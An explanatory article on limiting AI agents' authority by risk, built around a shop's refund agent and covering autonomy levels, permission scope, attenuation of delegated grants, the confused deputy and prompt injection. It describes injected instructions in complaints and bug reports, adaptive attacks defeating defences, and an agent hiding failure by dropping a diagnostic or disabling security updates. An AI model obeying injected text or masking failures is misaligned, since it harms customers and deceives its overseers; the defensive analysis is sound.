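# Risk-based delegation of authority to AI components

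## What is delegated to an AI component, and why the amount should depend on risk

Risk-based delegation is a way of deciding how much an AI component may do without approval. An AI component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from an AI model. Often it is an agent, a language model with tools that let it search a database, change a record or send a message. Delegating to a component means giving it the right to make decisions or take actions that a person or organisation would otherwise make or take. Under the risk-based approach, whoever installs the component limits that right according to how much harm an error could do and how likely people are to notice and undo it.

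An online shop might use an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, issues refunds of up to 100 dollars and sends emails. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent finds the order, refunds 40 dollars to the customer's card and emails the customer to confirm. No employee is involved. The shop has delegated all four tasks to the agent, but there is no obvious reason to delegate them all on the same terms.

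### From advice to action

Suppose first that the shop's software only reads the complaint and suggests a refund, and an employee decides. A wrong suggestion moves no money unless someone acts on it. Once the software can pay refunds itself, a mistake can move money without anyone else acting. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework written at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify this as the point where failures become actions instead of advice. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, that a language model becomes consequential when the system around it lets its outputs change something outside, such as a code repository, a website or a laboratory instrument.

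An AI component can do damage while appearing to succeed. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent assigned to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing on a supercomputer. The agent can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the run. It might get the job to finish by increasing the numerical damping, loosening the convergence tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reports the trouble, but each of these changes would hide evidence that the scientists needed. An agent that could only give advice would at least have to ask someone to drop the diagnostic.

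An AI component that only gives advice can also cause harm. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a work on AI decision support, uses a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. It argues that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when a manager still signs off. An employee who approves each refund after reading only the agent's summary of the complaint is in much the same position. So the step from advising to acting matters a good deal, but it does not separate safe uses from unsafe ones.

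Acting also involves many small choices that nobody spelled out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated tasks go wrong for users, points out that people who delegate a task also hand over considerable authority over how it is done. Zhu and Cai's example is the instruction to handle someone's travel, which leaves open the spending limit, the acceptable airports and whether a non-refundable ticket will do. "Deal with complaints" likewise leaves open whether a shop's agent may refund a customer who has lost the receipt, or admit in writing that the shop was at fault.

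### Capability, permission, autonomy and responsibility

A component's capability, meaning what it can do, can easily exceed its permission, meaning what it is allowed to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that is technically able to construct a valid order to a stockbroker but is not authorized to place one. The paper also holds that instructions in a prompt may steer an agent but do not by themselves create an enforceable boundary. The shop's model, for example, can fill in a refund of 5,000 dollars as easily as one of 50. Telling it in its instructions to stop at 100 dollars only guides it, so enforcing that limit requires something like a payment service that rejects larger refunds.

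Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's technical access can also exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. Organisations limit people's authority too. Zheng and colleagues observe that fully competent employees are routinely asked to get a signature before acting. In practice, permission does not track a model's quality. Zhu and Cai remark that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak one can hold broad credentials.

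Autonomy is how far the component proceeds without a person directing, approving or watching each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools available. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

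Data on actual use show that autonomy and risk vary separately. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model rate 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, scoring both risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are a model's judgements of single calls, some of which may have been simulations, so the exact scores deserve little weight. It is still plausible that people leave an agent alone when it checks servers and supervise it more closely when it opens medical files.

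Responsibility, the duty to answer for the outcome, is the only one of the four that does not move to the component at all. DeBardeleben calls the resulting mismatch accountability asymmetry. A scientist who considers loosening a check to make a run look successful knows that doing so may later damage their career, and this influences the decision. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off after an incident, but the model has no career at stake, so these measures change the system without acting as a deterrent.

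DeBardeleben partly accepts the reply that nobody punishes autopilots either, and that holding the deploying firm liable is enough. The firm is and should be responsible, but liability mostly comes after the failure, and something has to stop the bad action before it goes through. The shop therefore has to act on its responsibility for wrong refunds beforehand, by limiting what the agent can pay and deciding who checks it.

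### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what remains for the user to do, and name each level after the user's role. In the shop, the user is the employee who works with the agent, and the customer, who bears the consequences, has no influence over the level.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The shop's agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Finds an order when the employee asks |
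| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | Drafts the reply while the employee works out the refund |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and preferences while the agent leads | Handles the case, but asks how generous to be about a late return |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Prepares everything and waits for a yes before paying |
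| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | Pays and writes to the customer unaided |

The ladder has precedents in research on how people work with machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation. A model published in 2000 addressed the broader question of which functions of any system to automate, and how far.

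A higher level on this scale is not inherently better. Feng and colleagues see the first level as suited to high-stakes expert work, and the fourth to tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. Even at the fourth level, they worry that users will start approving actions without checking them, and that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are important enough to need approval. They concede that the risks of the fifth level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where errors cannot affect the outside world, and for work so complex that human intervention would make it worse.

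They also propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it on a task alone, then adding user involvement in stages and recording the least involvement with which it passes. This is in slight tension with their thesis that autonomy is separate from capability, since an agent that needs less help to pass is also a more capable agent.

A bigger problem is that an autonomy level doesn't specify what the agent is doing. Zhu and Cai object that placing systems on a single autonomy scale hides the variables that matter most for risk. Letting an agent look up an order at level 5 is a different decision from letting it move money at level 5. The shop can use the levels to describe how much authority it delegates, but it still needs a reason to choose a level for each kind of action.

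### The attributes of a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in February 2026, gives a fuller account of what should guide that choice. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and establishes trust between the parties. Splitting a job into pieces and handing them out does not alone meet this definition. The framework covers people delegating to AI, AI delegating to other AI, and AI delegating to people.

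They list eleven characteristics of a task. Five mostly describe the work: its complexity, duration, cost, resource requirements and constraints. The other six bear more directly on how much to hand over:

- Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be.
- Uncertainty covers ambiguity in the inputs and the surroundings, and doubt about whether the task will succeed.
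- Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check the result. Automated checks can settle whether a mathematical proof holds, while open-ended research needs a trusted worker or costly oversight.
- Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects.
- Contextuality is how much background the component needs and how sensitive it is, which determines how much private information the task exposes.
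- Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of taste. A compelling logo needs rounds of human feedback.

A single step can make a task irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible, but sending one outside the organisation as irreversible, like executing a financial trade or deleting a database. Sending the email therefore calls for a stricter rule than drafting it, even though the shop's agent may use the same model and write the same words in both cases.

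Permissions then depend on these attributes. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are not critical and are easy to reverse. In domains such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, they would grant access only when a task needs it and only for the task's duration, with human approval where appropriate. If a result is too costly or too subjective to check, they would divide the task further until each piece can be checked with available methods. They accept that very small tasks may not be worth any of this effort. They also warn against adding a person to the delegation chain who has no meaningful control and is there only to take the blame.

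The framework is a design proposal, and much of it concerns future markets in which agents bid for work under automated contracts. A shop with one refund agent can ignore that part. The framework also leaves the balance between competing aims to context, so it gives no general answer for a task that is critical but easy to check. The list of attributes is more useful because it helps readers focus on the task rather than the model's reputation.

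### Why risk sets the limit

The central idea, which DeBardeleben states most plainly, is that control "should follow the assessed risk, not simply the capability of the model". On this account, the limit on each AI component should depend on the harm an error could do, the uncertainty around the action, how easily someone can reverse it and how likely the institution is to notice a failure.

Capability alone is a poor guide to how much to delegate. If the shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, gets one in a hundred wrong, and can refund at most 100 dollars each time, the shop can lose at most 10,000 dollars a month on the mistakes. A model that errs a tenth as often lowers that maximum to 1,000 dollars. If the agent can also delete customer accounts, the better model makes a mass deletion less likely, but it doesn't limit the deletion's size or restore the accounts. DeBardeleben suggests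 that a modest model confined to a staging queue, where changes wait for review, may be safer in practice than a stronger one with direct access and sparse logs.

The setting matters for the same reason. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes an agent's behaviour as the product of four layers, only one of which is the model. It notes that the same agent has different data access and different stakes on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

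Capability still matters, and Zheng and colleagues use it as an upper bound on a component's autonomy. Governance then decides how much of that autonomy to allow. Anthropic found that people gave its models less latitude than the models could manage, which suggests that some supervision took effort but added little. In the same data, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. The last figure offers the shop limited reassurance because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to revert. Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the shop's agent does in almost every case it closes.

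*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) puts the dependence on risk into a formula. It defines a delegation envelope, the set of actions that a component may take on its own. An action $a$ belongs to the envelope if

$$\Pr[\text{the action meets all the conditions}] \ge \alpha(R(a)).$$

The conditions concern the action's meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's rules. $R(a)$ scores how severe the action is, and the threshold $\alpha$ never falls as severity rises. The shop might require 90% confidence before the agent looks up an order and 99% before it pays. The agent must ask at the edge of the envelope and escalate or abstain outside it. People approve the rule once instead of every action.

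The weak point is the probability on the left. If the model supplies it, the threshold is only as good as the model's estimate of its own reliability, and Tomašev and colleagues cite several studies in which models were overconfident even when wrong. This is a reason to rely on limits that hold whether or not the model is right, such as the 100-dollar ceiling.

Risk-based delegation draws on ideas from several fields. Computer security contributed least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists this rule among the field's foundations, along with complete mediation, which means checking every access. Economics contributed agency theory, which holds that delegation saves the delegator's attention but becomes risky when aims diverge and monitoring is expensive, as *Behavioural feasible set* recounts. Organisation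 theorists added that no one structure suits every task. DeBardeleben regards much of the remaining work as ordinary reliability engineering, and grants that a critic could accuse him of merely renaming it.

Put together, these traditions suggest seven factors for deciding how much to delegate:

- Authority scope is the set of actions, resources and amounts that the component may decide on or change.
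- Integration depth is how many other systems the component connects to, and how directly its outputs change them.
- Security and privacy exposure is what an attacker could make the component do, and what it could disclose.
- Recoverability is whether, how fast and at what cost someone can restore the state before an error.
- Observability is whether people can tell from records and signals what the component did, under whose authority and with what effect.
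- Operational impact is the damage an error would do to the services and processes that depend on the component.
- Stakeholder consequence is the effect on people, including those who never agreed to the delegation.

The same agent can take actions that are low-risk on one factor and high-risk on another. Looking up an order changes nothing, but it opens a customer's address and purchase history. A refund costs the shop at most 100 dollars. A careless email costs nothing to send, but it stays in the customer's inbox. Some schemes sort actions into delegation tiers, each with one autonomy level and one set of controls, because a single setting for the whole agent would be too loose for some of its actions or too tight for others.

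## Authority scope and integration depth: what the component can reach and change

Before deciding what its agent may do unsupervised, the shop needs a list of what the agent can do with its current access. A job description isn't enough, because an agent "for refunds" may hold a credential that also gives access to the price list, which the description would probably not mention.

### Listing a component's real authority

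The list starts with tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of some 177,000 tools for agents, treats an agent's tools as defining its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. It distinguishes perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something. From there the shop can work through six steps:

1. List every tool that the component can call.
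2. Write down the operations each tool offers. A "customer records" tool may find, create, update and delete.
3. Mark each operation as a read or a write.
4. Note where it takes effect: in a sandbox (a closed environment), in the organisation's own systems, or outside them.
5. Record any limits on amount, number, target and time, and name the system that enforces each one. A limit that exists only in the prompt doesn't count.
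6. Check what the component's credentials would allow if it ignored all of the above.

Counting an agent's tools understates what it can reach and change. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) lists 21 tools for an agent that works in Microsoft's finance and operations software. Thirteen operate the on-screen forms, six inspect, create, update or delete records, and two find and run custom actions on the server. A tool that runs custom actions can do whatever the company has installed there, so a single tool may give access to hundreds of operations. *How are AI agents used?* likewise finds that the action space is widened most by general-purpose action tools, which let an agent access and act in an unconstrained environment.

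The sixth step often reveals the most surprising access. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, compare the credentials that agents use. A static API key, in effect a long-lived password for software, works for anyone who holds it and covers a whole account or service. OAuth, the common standard for giving an application limited access to an account, allows narrower permissions. But a permission such as "send email" doesn't specify the recipient or the task, and it expires after a set time, whether or not the task is finished.

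For the shop's agent, the inventory might look like this:

| Tool | What the shop has in mind | What the agent's access allows | Limit that holds if the model errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages | The complaint in hand | The whole support inbox | None |
| Look up an order | The order of the customer who wrote | Every customer's orders | None |
| Issue a refund | One refund for a justified complaint | Any order, any number of times | 100 dollars per refund |
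| Send an email | A reply to that customer | Any address | None |

The 100-dollar ceiling doesn't stop the agent from refunding the same lamp five times. The shop can close most of these gaps without removing a tool, using what Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call tool fencing. A fence restricts the targets a tool can address or the values it accepts, and the tool itself rejects anything else. The shop could limit the lookup tool to orders placed by the sender of the message, and the email tool to that sender's address.

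The inventory also goes out of date. Surapani and colleagues describe tool-set drift, in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments, or a provider changes a tool's description. The agent's reach grows even though nobody has installed new code. They would require a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's description.

### Reach and autonomy as separate settings

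Safin and Balta adopt the five levels of autonomy from Feng and colleagues and add a separate scale of five levels of agency, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect.

| Agency level | What the component can do | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and draft from the text it receives | Summarises a complaint that an employee pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no access to external systems | Checks a return form for missing fields |
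| 3 | Read external sources without changing them | Looks up the order |
| 4 | Write to external systems in ways that are cheap to undo | Saves a draft reply for an employee to edit |
| 5 | Write in ways that are costly to undo | Pays the refund |

An agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. An agent that can update official records is workable if a person triggers every step. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal dashboard without anyone approving them is also workable, because it cannot alter any official record. Safin and Balta regard an agent with high agency and high autonomy, such as one that files contracts from start to finish, as the most valuable kind and the hardest to deploy.

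Safin and Balta disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether designers can set autonomy and reach independently. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct an error, so Safin and Balta argue that reach has to shrink to what the model can handle alone. The disagreement seems smaller than they suggest. A designer can change either one without changing the other, but many of the resulting combinations will be unacceptable. How quickly one must fall as the other rises is unknown, because the curves Safin and Balta draw of equally acceptable designs are, by their own description, sketches with no formal relationship behind them.

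The agency scale also sorts writes by how hard they are to undo, not by their size. A five-dollar refund and a transfer of the shop's entire bank balance are both level 5, so the level is of little use without the limits from the inventory. The level also depends on the recipient. Safin and Balta describe an agent in a public office that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They rate those emails level 4, partly because the staff who receive them can catch mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues class an email that leaves the organisation as irreversible, which would put the shop's messages to customers at level 5.

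The ExxonMobil framework by Zheng and colleagues pairs autonomy with capability instead of reach. Its capability levels run from C1, a model that returns results when called, to C5, a system able to run entire operations. Its levels of allowed autonomy, which don't line up with those of Feng and colleagues, are as follows:

- At A1 the agent performs single tasks on a person's command.
- At A2 it advises, and people carry out every action.
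- At A3 it carries out multi-step work under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way back or some other mitigation.
- At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves individual steps.
- At A5 it makes decisions within policies that people have set beforehand.

A system's capability level caps its authority level, so a C3 system can get at most A3. Reviewers then lower the authority level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a redesign. The framework sets the order of these steps, but the criteria for acceptable risk come from the company's existing risk questionnaires.

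One of the two deployed systems that Zheng and colleagues describe helps engineers with oil and gas wells, where staff review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company holds it at A2. Its answers are hard to verify independently, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

### Integration depth

The company's other system, which finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors, shows why an inventory of tools is not enough. Reviewers would rate each of its sub-agents C3 alone, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because the sub-agents together detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. They allow it only A3 because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the data pipelines downstream. The agent never writes to those pipelines, but they read the data it has changed.

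Zheng and colleagues also describe the repairs as reversible, even though they worry about unnoticed losses of data quality. Rerunning a job may restore the original table, but it won't correct a report that someone has already built from the bad version.

Integration depth therefore depends on who or what uses a component's output, and whether they check it first. Integration is shallow when an employee reads the output and decides what to do. It is deeper when the component writes directly to a system, and deeper still when other software acts on what it has written, as in Safin and Balta's second example. There, an agent turns the eligibility criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules and stores them in a database, without anyone approving each rule. Another part of the system then matches applicants against the rules. A sandbox stops the rules from reaching external systems,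 and the applicant has the final say where eligibility is unclear. Neither safeguard helps if a rule is unambiguous but wrong, and every applicant it covers would get the same wrong answer.

In the shop, the accounting software copies each refund into the books, and a stock system might record the broken lamp as returned. Both would treat the agent's entry as fact. Bucci and Lu add that a pipeline can produce outcomes nobody designed any component to produce, even when every component stays within its authority (*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group). Reviewing the components one at a time would miss such outcomes.

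Integration deepens again when agents pass work to other agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) identifies implicit trust as a key risk, since an agent may accept another agent's instructions or summary without verifying the authority behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to training, which generally doesn't teach models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. It also describes orphaned instances, which are agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. Checking permissions at the start of a task is therefore not enough in a long chain, and permission changes also have to interrupt work already under way.

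### Authority may only narrow

When one agent passes work to another, the standard rule is attenuation: the recipient may get the same authority or less, but never more. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states it as four conditions on a parent grant $p$ and the child grant $c$ made from it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Permissions}(c) &\subseteq \text{Permissions}(p)\\
\text{Scope}(c) &\subseteq \text{Scope}(p)\\
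\text{Budget}(c) &\le \text{Remaining budget}(p)\\
\text{End time}(c) &\le \text{End time}(p)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the shop splits its refund work between several agents, and an employee hands the first of them a queue of complaints. The chain for the broken lamp might run like this:

| Step | Grant | Permissions | Scope | Budget | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee to service agent | Read orders, refund, email | Today's 30 complaints | 1,000 dollars in total, 100 per refund | 6:00 pm |
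| 2 | Service agent to case agent | Read orders, refund | The lamp order | 40 dollars | 2:10 pm |
| 3 | Case agent to payment agent | Refund | The card used for the lamp order | 40 dollars, one payment | 2:05 pm |

If the payment agent malfunctions, the worst it can do with this grant is pay the customer the 40 dollars they were already going to receive. If the customer turns out to deserve 140 dollars, no agent in the chain can authorise it, because none of them ever had authority for a single refund that large. Under the *AOS* proposal, the system would need a new grant from an independent authority, which here means asking someone at the shop.

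When an agent hands out several grants at once, their sum must stay within the remaining budget. If 60 dollars remain and the service agent opens two cases at 40 dollars each, both grants are below 60 but together they come to 80. The system also has to deduct each grant in a single indivisible step so that two agents can't claim the same money.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that authority cannot grow under these conditions. Each step produces a grant no wider than the one before, so the last grant lies within the first. The proof assumes that an enforcement point verifies every step. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for such checks, verifies each hop's signature, narrowing and revocation status, and rejects chains that exceed a maximum depth. These checks can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on another system that took about 0.22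 milliseconds per hop, although the test used generated chains rather than real workloads.

Deciding whether one scope is narrower than another is hard to automate. "Read customer case 123" is clearly narrower than "read all support records", but software needs a definition of "narrower" for every kind of scope. In *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for authorisation across groups of agents, a model proposes restrictions suited to the subtask at each handoff, and ordinary code verifies that the new policy only adds restrictions. This check guarantees that authority never widens, but the model may still leave it broader than the subtask needs.

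Many current systems record the chain of delegation without narrowing the authority passed along it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange can list each party that acted for another, but that no infrastructure computes and enforces a smaller scope at each step. Bucci and Lu warn that people who cannot pass on a narrower permission may share their credentials instead, which makes it hard to trace who did what. They also note that excess authority compounds if each participant grants slightly more than the task requires.

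*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) estimates how much attenuation helps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a handoff requests more authority than the delegator has, $k$ the number of handoffs, and $d$ the probability that the system refuses such a request. The probability that the final action falls outside the original authority is

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1-d)\bigr)^k.$$

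With $\varepsilon$ at 5% and three handoffs, the result is about 14% if nothing refuses the excess requests, and about 1.5% if the system refuses 90% of them. The formula assumes that handoffs are independent, which is false when one attacker controls the input to the whole chain. It also assumes that checks are equally good everywhere, but handoffs between agents are usually the worst governed. It leaves out drift, actions that are within authority but not what the person wanted, which is the larger problem at every chain length according to the same work.

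*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that removing a hop is worth more than any classifier. Its own formula doesn't support a claim that strong. In the example above, going from three handoffs to two lowers the risk from 14% to about 10%, a much smaller reduction than the 90% check achieves. Shorter chains are still a sensible goal, particularly because a removed hop needs no check that might fail.

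### The confused deputy

Limiting a component's authority gives little protection if it can get a more powerful component to act for it. Hardy named this problem in *The confused deputy* (1988). A deputy is a program that acts for others using its own authority, and it is confused when it uses that authority for someone who has no right to the result. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites Hardy's paper and examines the same failure in agent frameworks.

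*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access because its administrative work requires it. If the agent answers, the employee gets data they could not have obtained from the database directly. Every identity check succeeds because the employee is who they claim to be and the agent's credential is valid. Formally, if $R$ is the set of permitted pairs, the problem arises when (user, resource) is not in $R$ but (agent, resource) is.

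A request can change as it passes between agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent pays with a valid credential. An attacker who can place text in the inbox can therefore use the agent's privileges. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a second agent to take the action for it.

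The usual remedy is to make the agent act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. That works for the shop's order lookup, because customers may see only their own orders. It doesn't work for refunds, because customers have no right to take money out of the shop's account and the agent has to use the shop's authority for their benefit. The shop therefore needs a rule about which requests justify using that authority, for example that the order exists, that the sender placed it and that nobody has refunded it yet. The payment service can check those facts, but the agent or an employee still has to judge whether the lamp arrived broken.

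### Ways of enforcing scope

Surapani and colleagues compare the main models of access control and find that no classical model maps cleanly onto agents.

| Model | How it decides | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Gives permissions to a role, such as "support assistant" | Differences between customers, cases and amounts within one role |
| Attribute-based | Evaluates facts about the requester, object, action and circumstances | Conditions on facts that only the model can supply, such as its purpose |
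| Relationship-based | Follows relations such as ownership or assignment | Whether a sequence of steps stays within an approved purpose |
| Capability-based | Lets whoever holds an unforgeable reference use it or pass on a narrower one | Limits finer than the reference itself: one for "the email service" still allows any email |
| Information-flow control | Labels data and restricts which actions it may influence | What a reader could infer from permitted data in combination |

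They recommend combining the models, and accept that the combination may become opaque or slow. A strict version of the capability approach would also prevent the confused deputy problem by design, because each component could use only the authority attached to the references it holds. None of the frameworks they reviewed enforces this along the whole path from user to tool.

The largest gap is that no standard mechanism in the sources they reviewed carries the user's instruction along with the payment. In their example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500, and the agent finds one for $847. A payment service can check the amount against the limit, but a $1,400 ticket would also pass that check. They found the same weakness in the documented platforms they examined. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, every call goes through a permission check, but an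 agent that helps another runs on permissions granted to a role rather than on a narrower share of the authority the user delegated.

Where a check is placed matters as much as the model behind it. Surapani and colleagues consider a calendar assistant that reads an invitation containing a request to email salary data to an outside address. A check built into the email tool has the recipient's address but not the invitation, so it can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A check in the software that coordinates the agent has the full history, but a sub-agent might call the email service by another route. A check at the email service itself is hard to bypass, but often has only a valid credential as evidence. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

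*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) addresses the missing link to the user. Its model, developed at Huawei, stores users, agents, delegations and resources as a graph of relationships, and adds agents to an organisation's existing permissions without rewriting them. An agent may use a resource only if an unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a person who has that permission, and the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource.

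In their example, Alice delegates to a planning agent until midnight. The planner delegates document reading to one agent and changes to the code repository to another. If a document contains an instruction to push the code to production, the reading agent may be influenced by it but has no access to the repository. When Alice's delegation expires, all the agents below her lose their access at once. The model also covers delegations that depend on conditions such as location, can extend only a fixed number of steps, or need several people's approval, though the last two require additions to the core design.

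Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent can obtain a permission unless some human at the top of its chain has it. This is weaker than attenuation because it doesn't require the reading agent to have less authority than the planner. In the example, the reading agent has less only because of conditions that someone must attach to each delegation. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of narrowing to future work, and whoever writes the policy must define how scopes are ordered. Another system would also have to track running totals, such as a daily refund budget. In tests on synthetic data with up to about 786,000 relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, and adding the agents made the average check take up to 2.2 times as long. These controls work only if an enforcement point intercepts every access, so a credential that works outside the system would bypass them.

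### Rating the refund agent

The shop's agent rates medium for authority scope on a scale of low, medium and high. The payment service caps each refund at a small amount, but the agent can read every customer's orders, email any address and refund the same order repeatedly. Limiting order lookups and emails to the customer who wrote in, and capping the total refund per order, would lower the rating to low without removing anything the agent needs.

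Integration depth is also medium. The agent writes directly to the payment service and to customers' inboxes, and the accounting software copies its refunds without checking them. The agent passes no work to other agents. The rating would rise to high if the shop let its stock system reorder lamps based on the agent's records, or connected the agent to a supplier's agent that acted on its claims.

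## Security and privacy: what delegation exposes

The estimates so far have treated a component's errors as accidents. If the shop's agent gets one refund in a hundred wrong, the mistakes fall on customers more or less at random, and the shop can work out their cost from the error rate. The error rate is no longer a reliable guide to the cost when someone searches for messages that produce a wrong refund in their favour and then sends those.

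Suppose one in fifty attempts to trick the agent succeeds. This hardly matters among ordinary customers, since few of them try. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, if the attempts are independent. The likelihood of harm therefore depends on the model's error rate, who can supply text to the component, and how often they can try.

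*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) compares manipulating an AI agent with manipulating an employee. Manipulating an employee takes social engineering, which organisations recognise as an attack and train their staff to resist. Anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer it, which takes less effort and is less familiar to organisations. Dykstra adds that an agent becomes more valuable to attackers as its authority grows. Wider authority therefore raises the risk estimate in two ways, by increasing both the damage from a successful attack and the number of people with a reason to attempt one.

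### Prompt injection

Attackers usually steer an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. They often have no direct contact with the agent and plant the text in a web page, document or email. In the shop, a complaint about a broken lamp might end with a line telling the assistant to send the last twenty orders to an outside address. The assistant can already read those orders and email anyone, so the attacker needs no further access.

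*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and has no built-in way to distinguish them. The centre therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a variant of the confused deputy problem that no known technique fully fixes. The Record quotes the centre's view that prompt injection will remain a residual risk, and that managing it may mean limiting what people use these systems for.

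Filters that try to detect injected text have a poor record against persistent attackers. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, run by researchers including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt their attempts, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and participants in a 500-person contest defeated all 12. Newer defences may do better, but a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop someone who keeps trying.

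Such attacks also happen outside the laboratory. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the coding tool Cline that began with an instruction in the title of a bug report. An AI agent sorted incoming reports, and the instruction started a chain of steps that led to compromised releases of the software.

### Advice to use agents only for low-risk work

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

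- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include pursuing a goal in ways nobody intended, such as disabling security updates to keep a server running.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent accepts another's invented output as fact.
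- Accountability risks arise when a decision passes through so many components that nobody can trace its cause.

An attacker can exploit several of these weaknesses at once. In the guidance's example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent. In a second scenario, an attacker enters through a customer support agent's scheduling add-on and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

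The agencies conclude that organisations should never grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this advice rules out the shop's agent, which handles home addresses and pays out money. But the same document recommends human approval before high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed that advice. The agencies may expect many organisations to ignore it. They also don't define "low-risk", so each organisation has to decide which tasks qualify.

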